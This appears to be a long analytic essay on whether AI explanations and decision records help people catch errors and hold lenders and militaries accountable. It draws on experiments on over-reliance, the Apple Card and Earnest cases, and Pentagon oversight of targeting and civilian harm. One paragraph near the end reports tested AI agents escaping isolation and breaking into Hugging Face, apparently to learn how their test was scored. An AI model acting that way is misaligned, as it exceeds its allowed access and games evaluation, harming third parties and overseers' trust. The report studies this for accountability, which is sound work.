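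In lending, a scorecard's own calculation is the strongest basis for a notice. A lender can also defend reasons from SHAP if it chose the settings in advance, the reasons stay the same when it reruns the software, and changing the stated factors changes the score as the notice implies. It shouldn't rely on a language model's chain of thought. If a language model makes the decision, the lender may be unable to show that the reasons in its notice were the principal ones. This is another reason to leave the decision to a scorecard.

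In war, investigators should give the most weight to the dated intelligence, the copy of the screen, and whatever the commander wrote before the strike. Drone video and radar tracks can confirm parts of that record, and the commander can answer questions about the rest. An image that highlights what the warehouse detector reacted to is weaker evidence. It can't show an officer what is behind a highlighted warehouse door, but it can give her a good reason to stop if the highlighted area is a row of parked trucks, because the software may not have found any rockets.

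## Do explanations improve the decisions of the people who read them?

Even a faithful explanation won't improve a decision if the reader ignores it or takes it as proof that the software is right. Researchers study how readers respond by giving people the same AI advice with and without an explanation and comparing the results.

People who discuss these experiments often confuse three outcomes. An explanation can lead readers to say they trust a system more, to agree with it more often, or to make correct decisions more often. A company may value the extra trust, but a wrongly refused borrower benefits only if the decisions become more accurate.

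### Apartment prices in Manhattan

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 1,250 people online to estimate the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side, most of them with help from a statistical model. Everyone who had a model saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices. The model used two facts about each apartment for some people and eight for others. About half of each group could also see the formula, which, for example, added $350,000 for each bathroom.

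People who saw the two-factor formula were the best at predicting what price the model would give. They also reported more confidence in their model than people who had the eight-factor model with its formula hidden, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But their own estimates were no closer to their model's. On ordinary apartments, people would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model's price.

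Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because of the bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't, even though the formula showed where the extra money came from. The same thing happened with 750 new people and prices scaled down to typical American levels. The researchers suspect that the formula gave people too much to read, so they overlooked the odd layout.

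This result is evidence against Rudin's expectation that readable models help people catch errors. It matters less for a bank's validators, who can spend weeks on one scorecard, than for an employee who has to work through many applications.

### When an explanation persuades

In most earlier experiments, the AI was much more accurate than the people it advised, so an explanation could raise their scores just by persuading them to accept the AI's answers. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. The 1,626 online workers in the study judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. About 100 people completed each version of each task.

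On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer, people were right 88% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

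But on the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more likely to be right when the AI was right and less likely to be right when it was wrong. The invented figures below, in which the AI is right in 840 of 1,000 cases, show how an explanation can raise agreement with the AI without raising accuracy.

| Outcome | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
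| AI right, reader accepts | 790 | 806 |
| AI right, reader rejects | 50 | 34 |
| AI wrong, reader accepts | 64 | 80 |
| AI wrong, reader rejects | 96 | 80 |
| Reader agrees with the AI | 854 | 886 |
| Reader is right | 886 | 886 |

With the explanation, the reader accepts 16 more of the AI's correct answers and 16 more of its mistakes, so she is right exactly as often as without it. However, the extra mistakes may do more harm than the extra correct answers do good, especially if the AI is nominating targets. A buyer of such software should therefore ask how often readers catch the AI's mistakes, as well as how often they are right overall.

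The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, an explanation of its answer improved people's accuracy by 5%. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes on this task and so learned to rely on it less.

People also liked some explanations that didn't help them. On the beer reviews, 70% of people rated the AI's assistance as useful when it came with explanations written by one of the researchers, compared with 57% when they saw only its answer and confidence. The explanations didn't make them more accurate. In a sample of written comments, 42% of people mentioned using the explanations, but only 5% said they had used them to check the AI's reasoning.

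### What hundreds of experiments add up to

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured each effect as Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average score of one group − average score of the other) / standard deviation

People with AI help did better than people alone, with an effect size (g) of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with help would beat about 74% of people without it. But people with AI help did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Explanations made no significant difference. The effects varied widely between experiments, so explanations may still help in some tasks and hurt in others.

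Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered more. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, an AI that was 73% accurate advised people on two tasks. When people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was still worse than the AI. When they classified pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task can also tell when to ignore advice. If so, a new loan officer may need an explanation more than an experienced one does, but is less able to judge it.

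The same team's latest analysis is more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover 420 papers on generative AI, most of them newer. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35). This time, the gain over people working alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

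One possible reason is that a chatbot's explanation often contains facts the reader didn't know, while a list of highlighted words in a beer review teaches the reader nothing new about the beer. A doctor may learn something useful from a chatbot's explanation even if it doesn't include what produced the chatbot's answer.

But the result comes from comparing different experiments, so those with explanations may also have had better AI or more expert participants. The researchers tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and they call the analysis exploratory. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Even if explanations caused the gain, it was measured against people working alone, so it doesn't show that readers became better at catching the AI's mistakes.

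### Explanations written by language models

In 2025, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with help from a language model and varied whether its answers came with explanations or sources. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

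The effect of sources supports requiring a link to the crash test when a chatbot recommends a car seat. The effect of contradictions is less reassuring, because if newer models write more consistent explanations without becoming equally more accurate, readers will lose a useful warning that an answer may be wrong.

In another set of experiments published in 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers even when the extra text didn't make the answers more accurate. A lender whose staff read a language model's justification for each refusal should therefore keep the text short and put the figures beside it.

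### Loan officers and applicants

Bansal and colleagues list an earlier experiment in which people predicted loan defaults with the help of an AI's predictions and explanations. On a scale where people alone scored 0 and the AI alone scored 1, people with this help scored 0.68, so they would have done better by copying the AI. But the participants were online workers, not loan officers, and the data left out refused applicants, so the experiment can't show whether an explanation would help a loan officer approve an applicant the AI had wrongly refused.

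Loan officers also work under different conditions. They may have sales targets, a manager who asks about every override, and documents that were not part of the model's input. Participants in the beer experiment learned after each review whether they had been right. A loan officer may wait years to find out whether she was right about a loan, so she has far fewer chances to learn when the explanations are misleading.

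In 2013, Daniel Paravisini and Antoinette Schoar reported a randomised trial with credit committees at a Colombian bank that lends to small businesses. Credit scores made the committees more productive and the lending more profitable. The committees also worked harder when they knew that a score would arrive after their own assessment. The trial did not test the effect of giving reasons for the scores, but it is better evidence about credit underwriting than experiments that use beer reviews.

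A refused applicant needs a reason that tells her what to change. The apartment experiment offers indirect evidence on this, because participants had to predict the model's output. They predicted it best when they saw the two-factor formula. Those who saw all eight factors and their weights did worse than those who saw no formula. A lender that printed its whole scorecard on every notice might therefore leave many applicants more confused, which supports the official advice to give no more than about four reasons.

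People sometimes act on information about their credit. Tatiana Homonoff and colleagues ran a field experiment with more than 400,000 American student-loan borrowers, some of whom received messages saying they could see their credit score. Those who got the messages paid late less often, and their scores rose slightly. But the messages may have worked partly as reminders to pay, and they didn't explain why a lender had refused someone credit.

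Bauer and colleagues ask whether consumers will be satisfied with explanations that are accurate but generic and hard to understand. Satisfaction would be a poor test of a refusal notice. A lender could instead randomly assign refused applicants different versions of the notice, then count how many in each group found an error in their file or qualified when they reapplied.

### Recommendations that people like

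Long before chatbots, designers of recommendation software noticed that the explanations people like don't always help them. In 2005 Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney asked people to rate recommended books twice, first after seeing only an explanation of the recommendation and again after reading about the book. A chart of similar readers' ratings led people to rate the book too highly at first. Their first ratings were closer to their second when the explanation listed the words from the book's description, or the reader's own past ratings, that had led to the recommendation.

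In 2012, Nava Tintarev and Judith Masthoff reported four studies with films and cameras. Explanations tailored to each user's interests made people's choices worse, although the researchers had expected them to help. The tailored explanations may have made people more satisfied.

Explanations can affect both how well people choose and how satisfied they are, but sometimes they improve one while worsening the other. A streaming service can reasonably aim only for satisfaction, but a parent who likes the explanation for a car seat recommendation may stop looking for crash test results.

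### Ten seconds to identify an aircraft

Military crews can make fatal mistakes by trusting a machine too much or too little. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The crews usually favoured the automatic settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

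In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries respond to advice from an AI system or a human analyst. Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, the person then received this advice and could change their answer.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The figure peaked at 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it. But they made the advice right or wrong at random, so changing an answer may have corrected a mistake or introduced one. The percentages therefore measure agreement with the advice and don't show which group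 made better decisions.

Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring mistakes. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, the cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3% of cases, compared with 18.2% for the survey group.

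The cadets' training may explain the difference, but they were also better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft and the others 52%, hardly better than guessing. People who can identify an aircraft themselves have less reason to take advice. The researchers adjusted for the practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. Another possible explanation is that the cadets took part in 2025, three years after the others, when people had much more experience of AI.

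Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, but that figure probably exaggerates how much people distrusted the AI. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer, and the number of rounds suggests that they included people whose first answer was already right and who therefore had nothing to change.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. The description made little difference to the public. The cadets' response would be sensible in a real headquarters, but in the experiment the "tested" adviser was no more likely to be right. A reassuring label could therefore mislead an officer as easily as a reassuring explanation could.

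Neither experiment showed anyone an explanation, so they measured how people respond to advice but not whether explanations would have helped. They also left out most of what happens in a command post. The cadets risked nothing, looked at one aircraft at a time and had no superior waiting for an answer. A colonel whose decision could kill civilians may be more careful than a cadet doing a survey for a little course credit, or less careful if he is exhausted and has a queue of targets.

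The advice in these experiments was also wrong about half the time. A real detector might be right for weeks, which can make its users less alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied, so the cadets' low error rate may not last through a long campaign.

### What reduces over-reliance

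One remedy is to warn people about unusual cases. In their fourth experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues told some people when an apartment had an unusual combination of features. Among those who were warned, people who could see the formula corrected the model's mistake about as well as people who couldn't. But the researchers knew in advance which apartments were unusual, and a lender or an army often won't know which of its cases are. Warnings work best for problems that a machine can detect with a simple rule, such as a blank income field or an 11-day-old video.

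Another is to have people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. In the third apartment experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model. The researchers then measured how far each person moved towards its prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1.05 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. People who saw the two-factor formula didn't move noticeably further toward the prediction than people for whom the eight-factor formula was hidden. But people who saw a formula corrected the model's large mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments, perhaps because they had already noticed the odd layout. This comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers didn't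 randomly assign people to make their own estimate before or after seeing the prediction.

In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some people saw the AI's recommendation and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait, or ask for the recommendation. These designs reduced over-reliance on the AI, but people gave the lowest ratings to the ones that reduced it most, so a company that chooses software by asking staff what they like would probably reject them. The designs also gave more help to people who enjoy hard thinking than to people who don't.

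Deciding before seeing the software's answer also takes time. A loan officer can spend a few extra minutes on a refusal, but the army officer in the Maven example has only 72 seconds per target. An officer may also become attached to a first answer and reject good advice. One compromise is to require a first decision only when a mistake would be hard to undo, and to record it so that an investigator can see what the officer thought before getting the software's advice.

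Bansal and colleagues tried changing the explanation instead. Their AI explained only its own answer when its confidence was high, and also gave the case for the alternative when its confidence was low. People became less likely to follow the AI when its confidence was low, but their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve. They had learned when to doubt the AI but not which answer was right, and they still had to catch the mistakes it made with high confidence.

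Explanations work better when they make an answer easy to check. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with help from an AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard to solve alone and the explanation made the AI's route quick to verify. Higher pay for correct answers also made people less likely to accept wrong ones, so higher stakes can make readers more careful. But people solving a maze can check the route using the maze itself, while an officer who wants to know what is inside a warehouse may have to send another drone.

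People and AI can also divide the work. In *AutoAnalysis*, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, although this result is exploratory too. A lender could have software extract an applicant's income from her bank statements and an employee decide whether an unusual payment counts as income.

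## Do the records lead to correction or accountability?

People often miss a machine's mistake when they make a decision, so much of a record's value depends on what someone does with it later. An investigator may find a fault or rule out a suspected one, but neither finding necessarily helps the person who complained.

### The Apple Card complaints

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit on Apple's new card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent couldn't explain the difference. One of Apple's co-founders then reported a similar gap with his wife. Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, reviewed both couples' files and within days raised the women's limits to match their husbands'.

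The state's financial regulator took much longer to find out whether the bank had discriminated. For its New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), it interviewed people who had complained, read several thousand pages of records and analysed the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. It used regression, which compares people after allowing for other differences between them. A simple version would be

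limit = a + b × credit score + c × income + d × woman

Here "woman" is 1 for a female applicant and 0 for a male one, and the data determine the values of a, b, c and d. If d is clearly below zero, women are getting lower limits than men with the same score and income. Data on 400,000 applicants can show this, but data on a single couple can't, because husband and wife may differ in many ways.

The department concluded that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results, and it found no evidence of deliberate discrimination or disparate impact. In the couples who complained, the spouses typically had different credit scores. In some cases, only one spouse's name was on the mortgage, so only that spouse had a record of repaying it.

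I find the conclusion credible, but the department didn't publish its equation or estimates, so outsiders can't check which factors it controlled for. The choice of factors matters because if past discrimination left women with shorter credit histories, comparing women and men with equal histories won't reveal that effect. The department acknowledged that lawful scoring can perpetuate old inequalities in this way.

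The department's main criticism concerned explanations. When it asked about individual complaints, the bank could identify the factors behind every decision, such as debts, income and missed payments, but the customers had not known what those factors were. According to the department, the law required the bank to explain a refusal but not a low credit limit, and new cardholders had to wait six months before they could appeal.

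Goldman Sachs dropped the waiting period after the publicity. In June 2020, it and Apple started a programme that gave some refused applicants a list of steps that would lead to approval, such as paying off overdue balances. By the time of the report, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had been approved. These applicants knew what to do next, although some of those approved would have qualified anyway, and there was no comparison group.

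The two women whose husbands complained publicly got higher credit limits within days, before any regulator had looked at the data. That correction didn't depend on good records, but the investigation did. It took 16 months and cleared the bank, which is also a useful outcome.

### Earnest's list of reasons

On 10 July 2025, Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a company that mainly makes and refinances student loans (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025)). The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* sets out the terms and the state's allegations. Earnest denies the allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

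Several allegations concern adverse action notices. Employees who refused an applicant by hand chose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Earnest's models scored applicants partly on educational factors, including the average default rate of former students at their college, but versions of the menu left out some of these factors. If the real reason wasn't on the menu, employees picked another. An applicant whose college had counted against her might have received a notice giving a different reason and spent a year trying to fix that instead.

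Earnest later used software to generate the reasons for refusals. When the software failed to produce a specific reason, an employee with no insight into the model had to work out why it had refused the applicant. The CFPB's 2022 circular addressed a similar problem.

The state also alleged that, until 2018, employees could override the model's recommendations and had no set way to record why. Investigators found some of the missing information in internal chats, where employees discussed their uncertainty and one another's biases. Those chats can show that decisions were inconsistent, but they are a poor substitute for recording a reason in each applicant's file.

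The settlement requires much better records than federal law does:

| Subject | What Earnest must do |
|---|---|
| Each decision | Keep documentation for four years, compared with the usual federal minimum of 25 months for applications |
| Each applicant's data | Keep the inputs, the model's prediction, how Earnest used it and the result |
| Each model | List its algorithm, data, parameters, dates of use and fair-lending test results |
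| Each notice | Have a way to check that every reason is accurate |
| Choice of model | Have methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models |
| Outside checks | Report to the attorney general each year for three years after an initial report; supply raw data on Massachusetts consumers on request |

The requirement for interpretable models is close to what Rudin recommends, but the settlement doesn't define "interpretable", so Earnest has some latitude in deciding which models qualify. The list of parameters and dates should make it possible to recalculate an old score after Earnest replaces the model.

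The settlement does less for past applicants. The attorney general decides how to spend the $2.5 million and may give some of it to consumers, but Earnest doesn't have to reconsider old refusals or send corrected notices. The settlement doesn't stop applicants from suing, because only the attorney general gave up claims. But Earnest stopped using the college default rate in its refinancing model in September 2017, and borrowers normally have five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so most of those affected would have run out of time before they could learn from the settlement that they had grounds to sue.

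### Who enforces credit law now

The CFPB has less capacity to bring such cases than it had two years ago. In April 2025 it told its staff in an internal memo to halve examinations, concentrate on the largest banks, and pursue lending discrimination only where they could prove intent and identify victims. The same month the bureau's leaders sent dismissal notices to about 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 employees. A federal judge blocked the dismissals, and litigation continued. In July 2025 Congress nearly halved the maximum funding the bureau can draw from the Federal Reserve.

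A drop in examinations matters most for faults that applicants can't see. A borrower can complain about a false statement in her notice, but she can't analyze the lender's data on its other customers.

*Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company*, by the law firm Frost Brown Todd, describes the Earnest settlement as the latest example of states acting after the federal government scaled back enforcement. Massachusetts used its own consumer protection law to enforce the federal duty to give accurate reasons. The CFPB's 2026 rule left that duty unchanged but weakened the federal basis for the state's disparate impact claims, so a similar case today would have to rely more on state law.

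But states can't fully replace a national regulator. New York could examine the Apple Card data because Goldman Sachs' bank had a New York charter. Federal law generally leaves routine examination of national banks to the OCC, although the Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that states can sue those banks to enforce valid state laws. Massachusetts can ask Earnest for data on Massachusetts consumers, but that won't help a borrower in a state whose attorney general isn't interested. The state examiners' new AI framework may spread the work more evenly from 2027, but it is optional. Two cases are too few to show how much enforcement has been lost or replaced, but I would guess the states have filled a modest part of the gap.

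### Ten military AI projects

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the US military for Congress. On 14 October 2026 it published *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of how the Pentagon applies its principles for responsible AI. GAO asked ten parts of the military about one AI project each, including projects on automatic target recognition and AI agents.

| Question | Answers from the ten officials |
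|---|---|
| Do the project's requirements align with the responsible-AI tenets? | Four said that none did |
| Will someone continuously monitor the outputs after deployment? | Seven said yes; three didn't know |
| Has your office identified risks in operational use? | Six said yes; four said no |

EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) sets out these answers, which date from the summer of 2025. Some projects were at an early stage, KJZZ notes, so an official who didn't know about monitoring may have been asked too soon. The Pentagon had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026, and GAO warned that ten can't represent them. Even if GAO had picked the ten at random, four such answers out of ten would be consistent with a true share of between about 12% and 74% of projects.

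The Pentagon's responsible-AI division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials said it was unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April. The council that coordinates the work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in four parts of the military said collaboration could have helped with problems they faced in that period.

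The military may also lack records that its suppliers hold. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post about the review, reports that the Air Force complained that suppliers disclosed too little about the data, algorithms or characteristics of their proprietary models. If that is right, an investigator could have full access to Air Force files and still not find out how a model was trained.

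GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed by email but had done neither by 22 October. GAO can't order the Pentagon to act. In an earlier case, GAO recommended that the Pentagon set a timeline for identifying its AI workforce. The Pentagon sent a plan in August 2024, and GAO had received nothing further by September 2025. GAO has asked Congress to consider making such recommendations compulsory.

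### Records of civilian harm

After a strike, the military needs people who collect reports of civilian deaths and compare them with its own files. The Pentagon adopted a plan for this work in 2022 and was supposed to carry out the plan by the end of 2025. In May 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general found that it had not fully met any of the plan's 11 objectives. Al Jazeera's *تقرير داخلي للبنتاغون*, an Arabic article based on The Intercept's reporting, says the Pentagon had stopped funding a platform for tracking civilian harm, the steering committee had stopped meeting, and many of the staff had left or moved. The inspector general warned that the Pentagon might not be complying with its own policies, which are based on federal law.

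Wes Bryant, who used to run the assessments at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre, called the inspector general's report a whitewash because it ignored what he says was a deliberate attempt to close the programme. He knows the programme well, but he also has a grievance because he was removed from his post. Staffing figures support part of his account. The centre went from 40 people to nine during 2025, and the equivalent team at the command responsible for the Middle East went from ten to one, according to Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, which also draws on The Intercept.

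Another cut affected evidence from outside the military. The British monitoring group Airwars tried to send records of civilian casualties to the command responsible for Latin America, but was told that the command had no system for handling them.

Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining civilian protection work. Truthout adds that service members also use Maven to assess where civilians are. This could save time, but if Maven's data wrongly list a building as military, an assessment that relies on the same data will probably repeat the mistake. A person who checks other sources is more likely to catch it.

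The Pentagon still sends Congress a yearly report on civilian casualties. It acknowledged 153 deaths in 2025, not counting people killed in strikes on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific (CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026)). According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026), two attacks in Yemen caused 148 of the 153 deaths, and 18 other incidents were still under investigation. Zahn (2026), in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps*, says that the military has yet to account for dozens of victims from that year.

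Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, report that the backlash against civilian deaths could lead to a partial restoration of the programme. If so, public pressure will have done more than the yearly reports to restore it.

### What is known about Minab

The strike on the school in Minab came after most of these cuts. The Pentagon's annual report on 2026 isn't due until next year, so the public has to rely on other counts. The highest count comes from *رسوایی تازه واشنگتن؛ حذف نظارت بر کشتار غیرنظامیان در جنگهای آمریکا*, published by ABNA, a partisan Iranian news agency.

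| Source | People killed | Children killed |
|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch | Reportedly over 150 | Most of the dead |
| Truthout | Over 150 | Over 100 |
| ABNA | No separate total | At least 168 pupils |

Another published count is at least 123 children. These figures are all minimums or rough descriptions, so they don't strictly contradict one another, but they leave the number of dead children uncertain by several dozen.

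The cause is harder to establish. Unnamed officials have described an outdated target entry. Truthout repeats reports that service members used AI to help select the school, but offers no evidence of what the software did. The table lists the main claims separately.

| Claim | Public evidence | Record that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The target entry was out of date | Consistent accounts from unnamed officials | The entry, with every change and its date |
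| An analyst had noticed changes at the site | The same officials; the note was in a separate system | The note and a list of who opened it |
| AI identified the school as a target | Unverified reports | Maven's output for that building, with the model version |
| Maven should have warned of old data | Some staff expected it to; Palantir denies that its software was at fault | The contract, the settings and any alerts |
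| Staff ignored warnings to re-check old intelligence | Unnamed sources | The warnings, the recipients and the approval log |

"AI contributed" could mean several things. A detector might have labelled the school as a military building in a satellite image. Or Maven might only have displayed an entry that a person wrote years earlier, in which case the software passed on a human error. A language model could have summarised a file and left out its date. AI could even have contributed without processing this target, by producing so many others that staff had no time to check it.

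Each possibility calls for a different remedy, since retraining a detector would not correct an old database entry. Public evidence best supports the old entry as where the mistake began, but it can't show whether AI added to it. The Pentagon presumably has records that could show this.

Investigators had much better evidence about an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which published its inquiry in August, used the saved messages to establish that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had taken part in the break-in. METR also judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. The counts are more reliable than the motive, because a model's reasoning may not reflect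 what produced its actions. But developers need some idea of the motive to decide what to change, and a log of network traffic alone would have provided little. METR had no power to demand these records or order a remedy, so it depended on OpenAI's cooperation.

### Who could demand the records

In each of these cases, someone other than the affected person controlled the records.

| Case | Who could demand the records | Who could read them | What followed |
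|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Card | New York's financial regulator | Its staff; the public got a summary | No penalty; faster appeals; a route to approval for some |
| Earnest | The Massachusetts attorney general | Her staff; the public got the allegations | A payment, better records and yearly reports |
| Ten military AI projects | GAO, for Congress | Its auditors; the public got a report | Two recommendations, neither carried out by late October |
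| Civilian-harm programme | The Pentagon's inspector general | Its staff; the public got the findings | A warning; possibly a partial restoration |
| Minab | Pentagon investigators; Congress, if it used its powers | Mostly Pentagon officials | No published finding |
| Hugging Face break-in | Nobody outside OpenAI, for METR's inquiry | METR, with OpenAI's cooperation | A public account, with no power to enforce changes |

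Regulators can sue or penalize a lender that refuses to cooperate, so Massachusetts could make Earnest agree to keep its records for four years. GAO has no such power, and when its recommendations aren't carried out, it can only keep listing them as open.

A refused borrower can also sue, and a court can order the lender to hand over documents, much as the judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve its chat logs. Relatives of people killed by the US military can hardly ever get documents this way, because American courts usually dismiss lawsuits over combat operations. The Pentagon can offer them a condolence payment but isn't required to.

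### Secrecy and cleared inspectors

The military has good reasons to keep some of these records secret. A full strike file could reveal where its satellites were looking, who its informants were and which signs the software uses to recognise a target. An enemy that learned those signs could hide rockets better or make a school look like a barracks. Even an honest, well-run army couldn't give every bereaved family the complete file during a war.

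Even when records are kept from the public, inspectors with security clearances can read them and check whether the military fixes the problems they find. The Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG), for example, evaluated how the department's AI office governs and buys AI. The redacted public version lists two recommendations. The inspector general verified that the AI office had already completed one, and the office had agreed to act on the other or proposed a suitable alternative. That is a better result than many public scandals produce, though a recommendation about how an office buys software is easier to accept than a finding that an officer broke the law.

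Inspectors with security clearances are effective only if they are independent and have enough staff. The defence secretary can stop an inspector general's investigation that involves sensitive operational plans, but must give Congress his reasons. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration has fired inspectors general. According to Truthout, the nine people left at the civilian protection centre aren't allowed to investigate Minab, so some of the government's own specialists can't use the records either.

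The security argument is also weaker for some facts than for others. The inspector general could say that the Pentagon had stopped paying for its civilian-harm platform without helping an enemy find targets. At Minab, the Pentagon could probably publish when someone last checked the building, whether Maven gave an alert and how many people approved the strike, without revealing how it photographed the site. It might reply that an enemy would still learn from such dates, for example, how rarely the US military re-checks its targets. A cleared inspector would be better placed to judge that claim than the officials whom the answer would embarrass.
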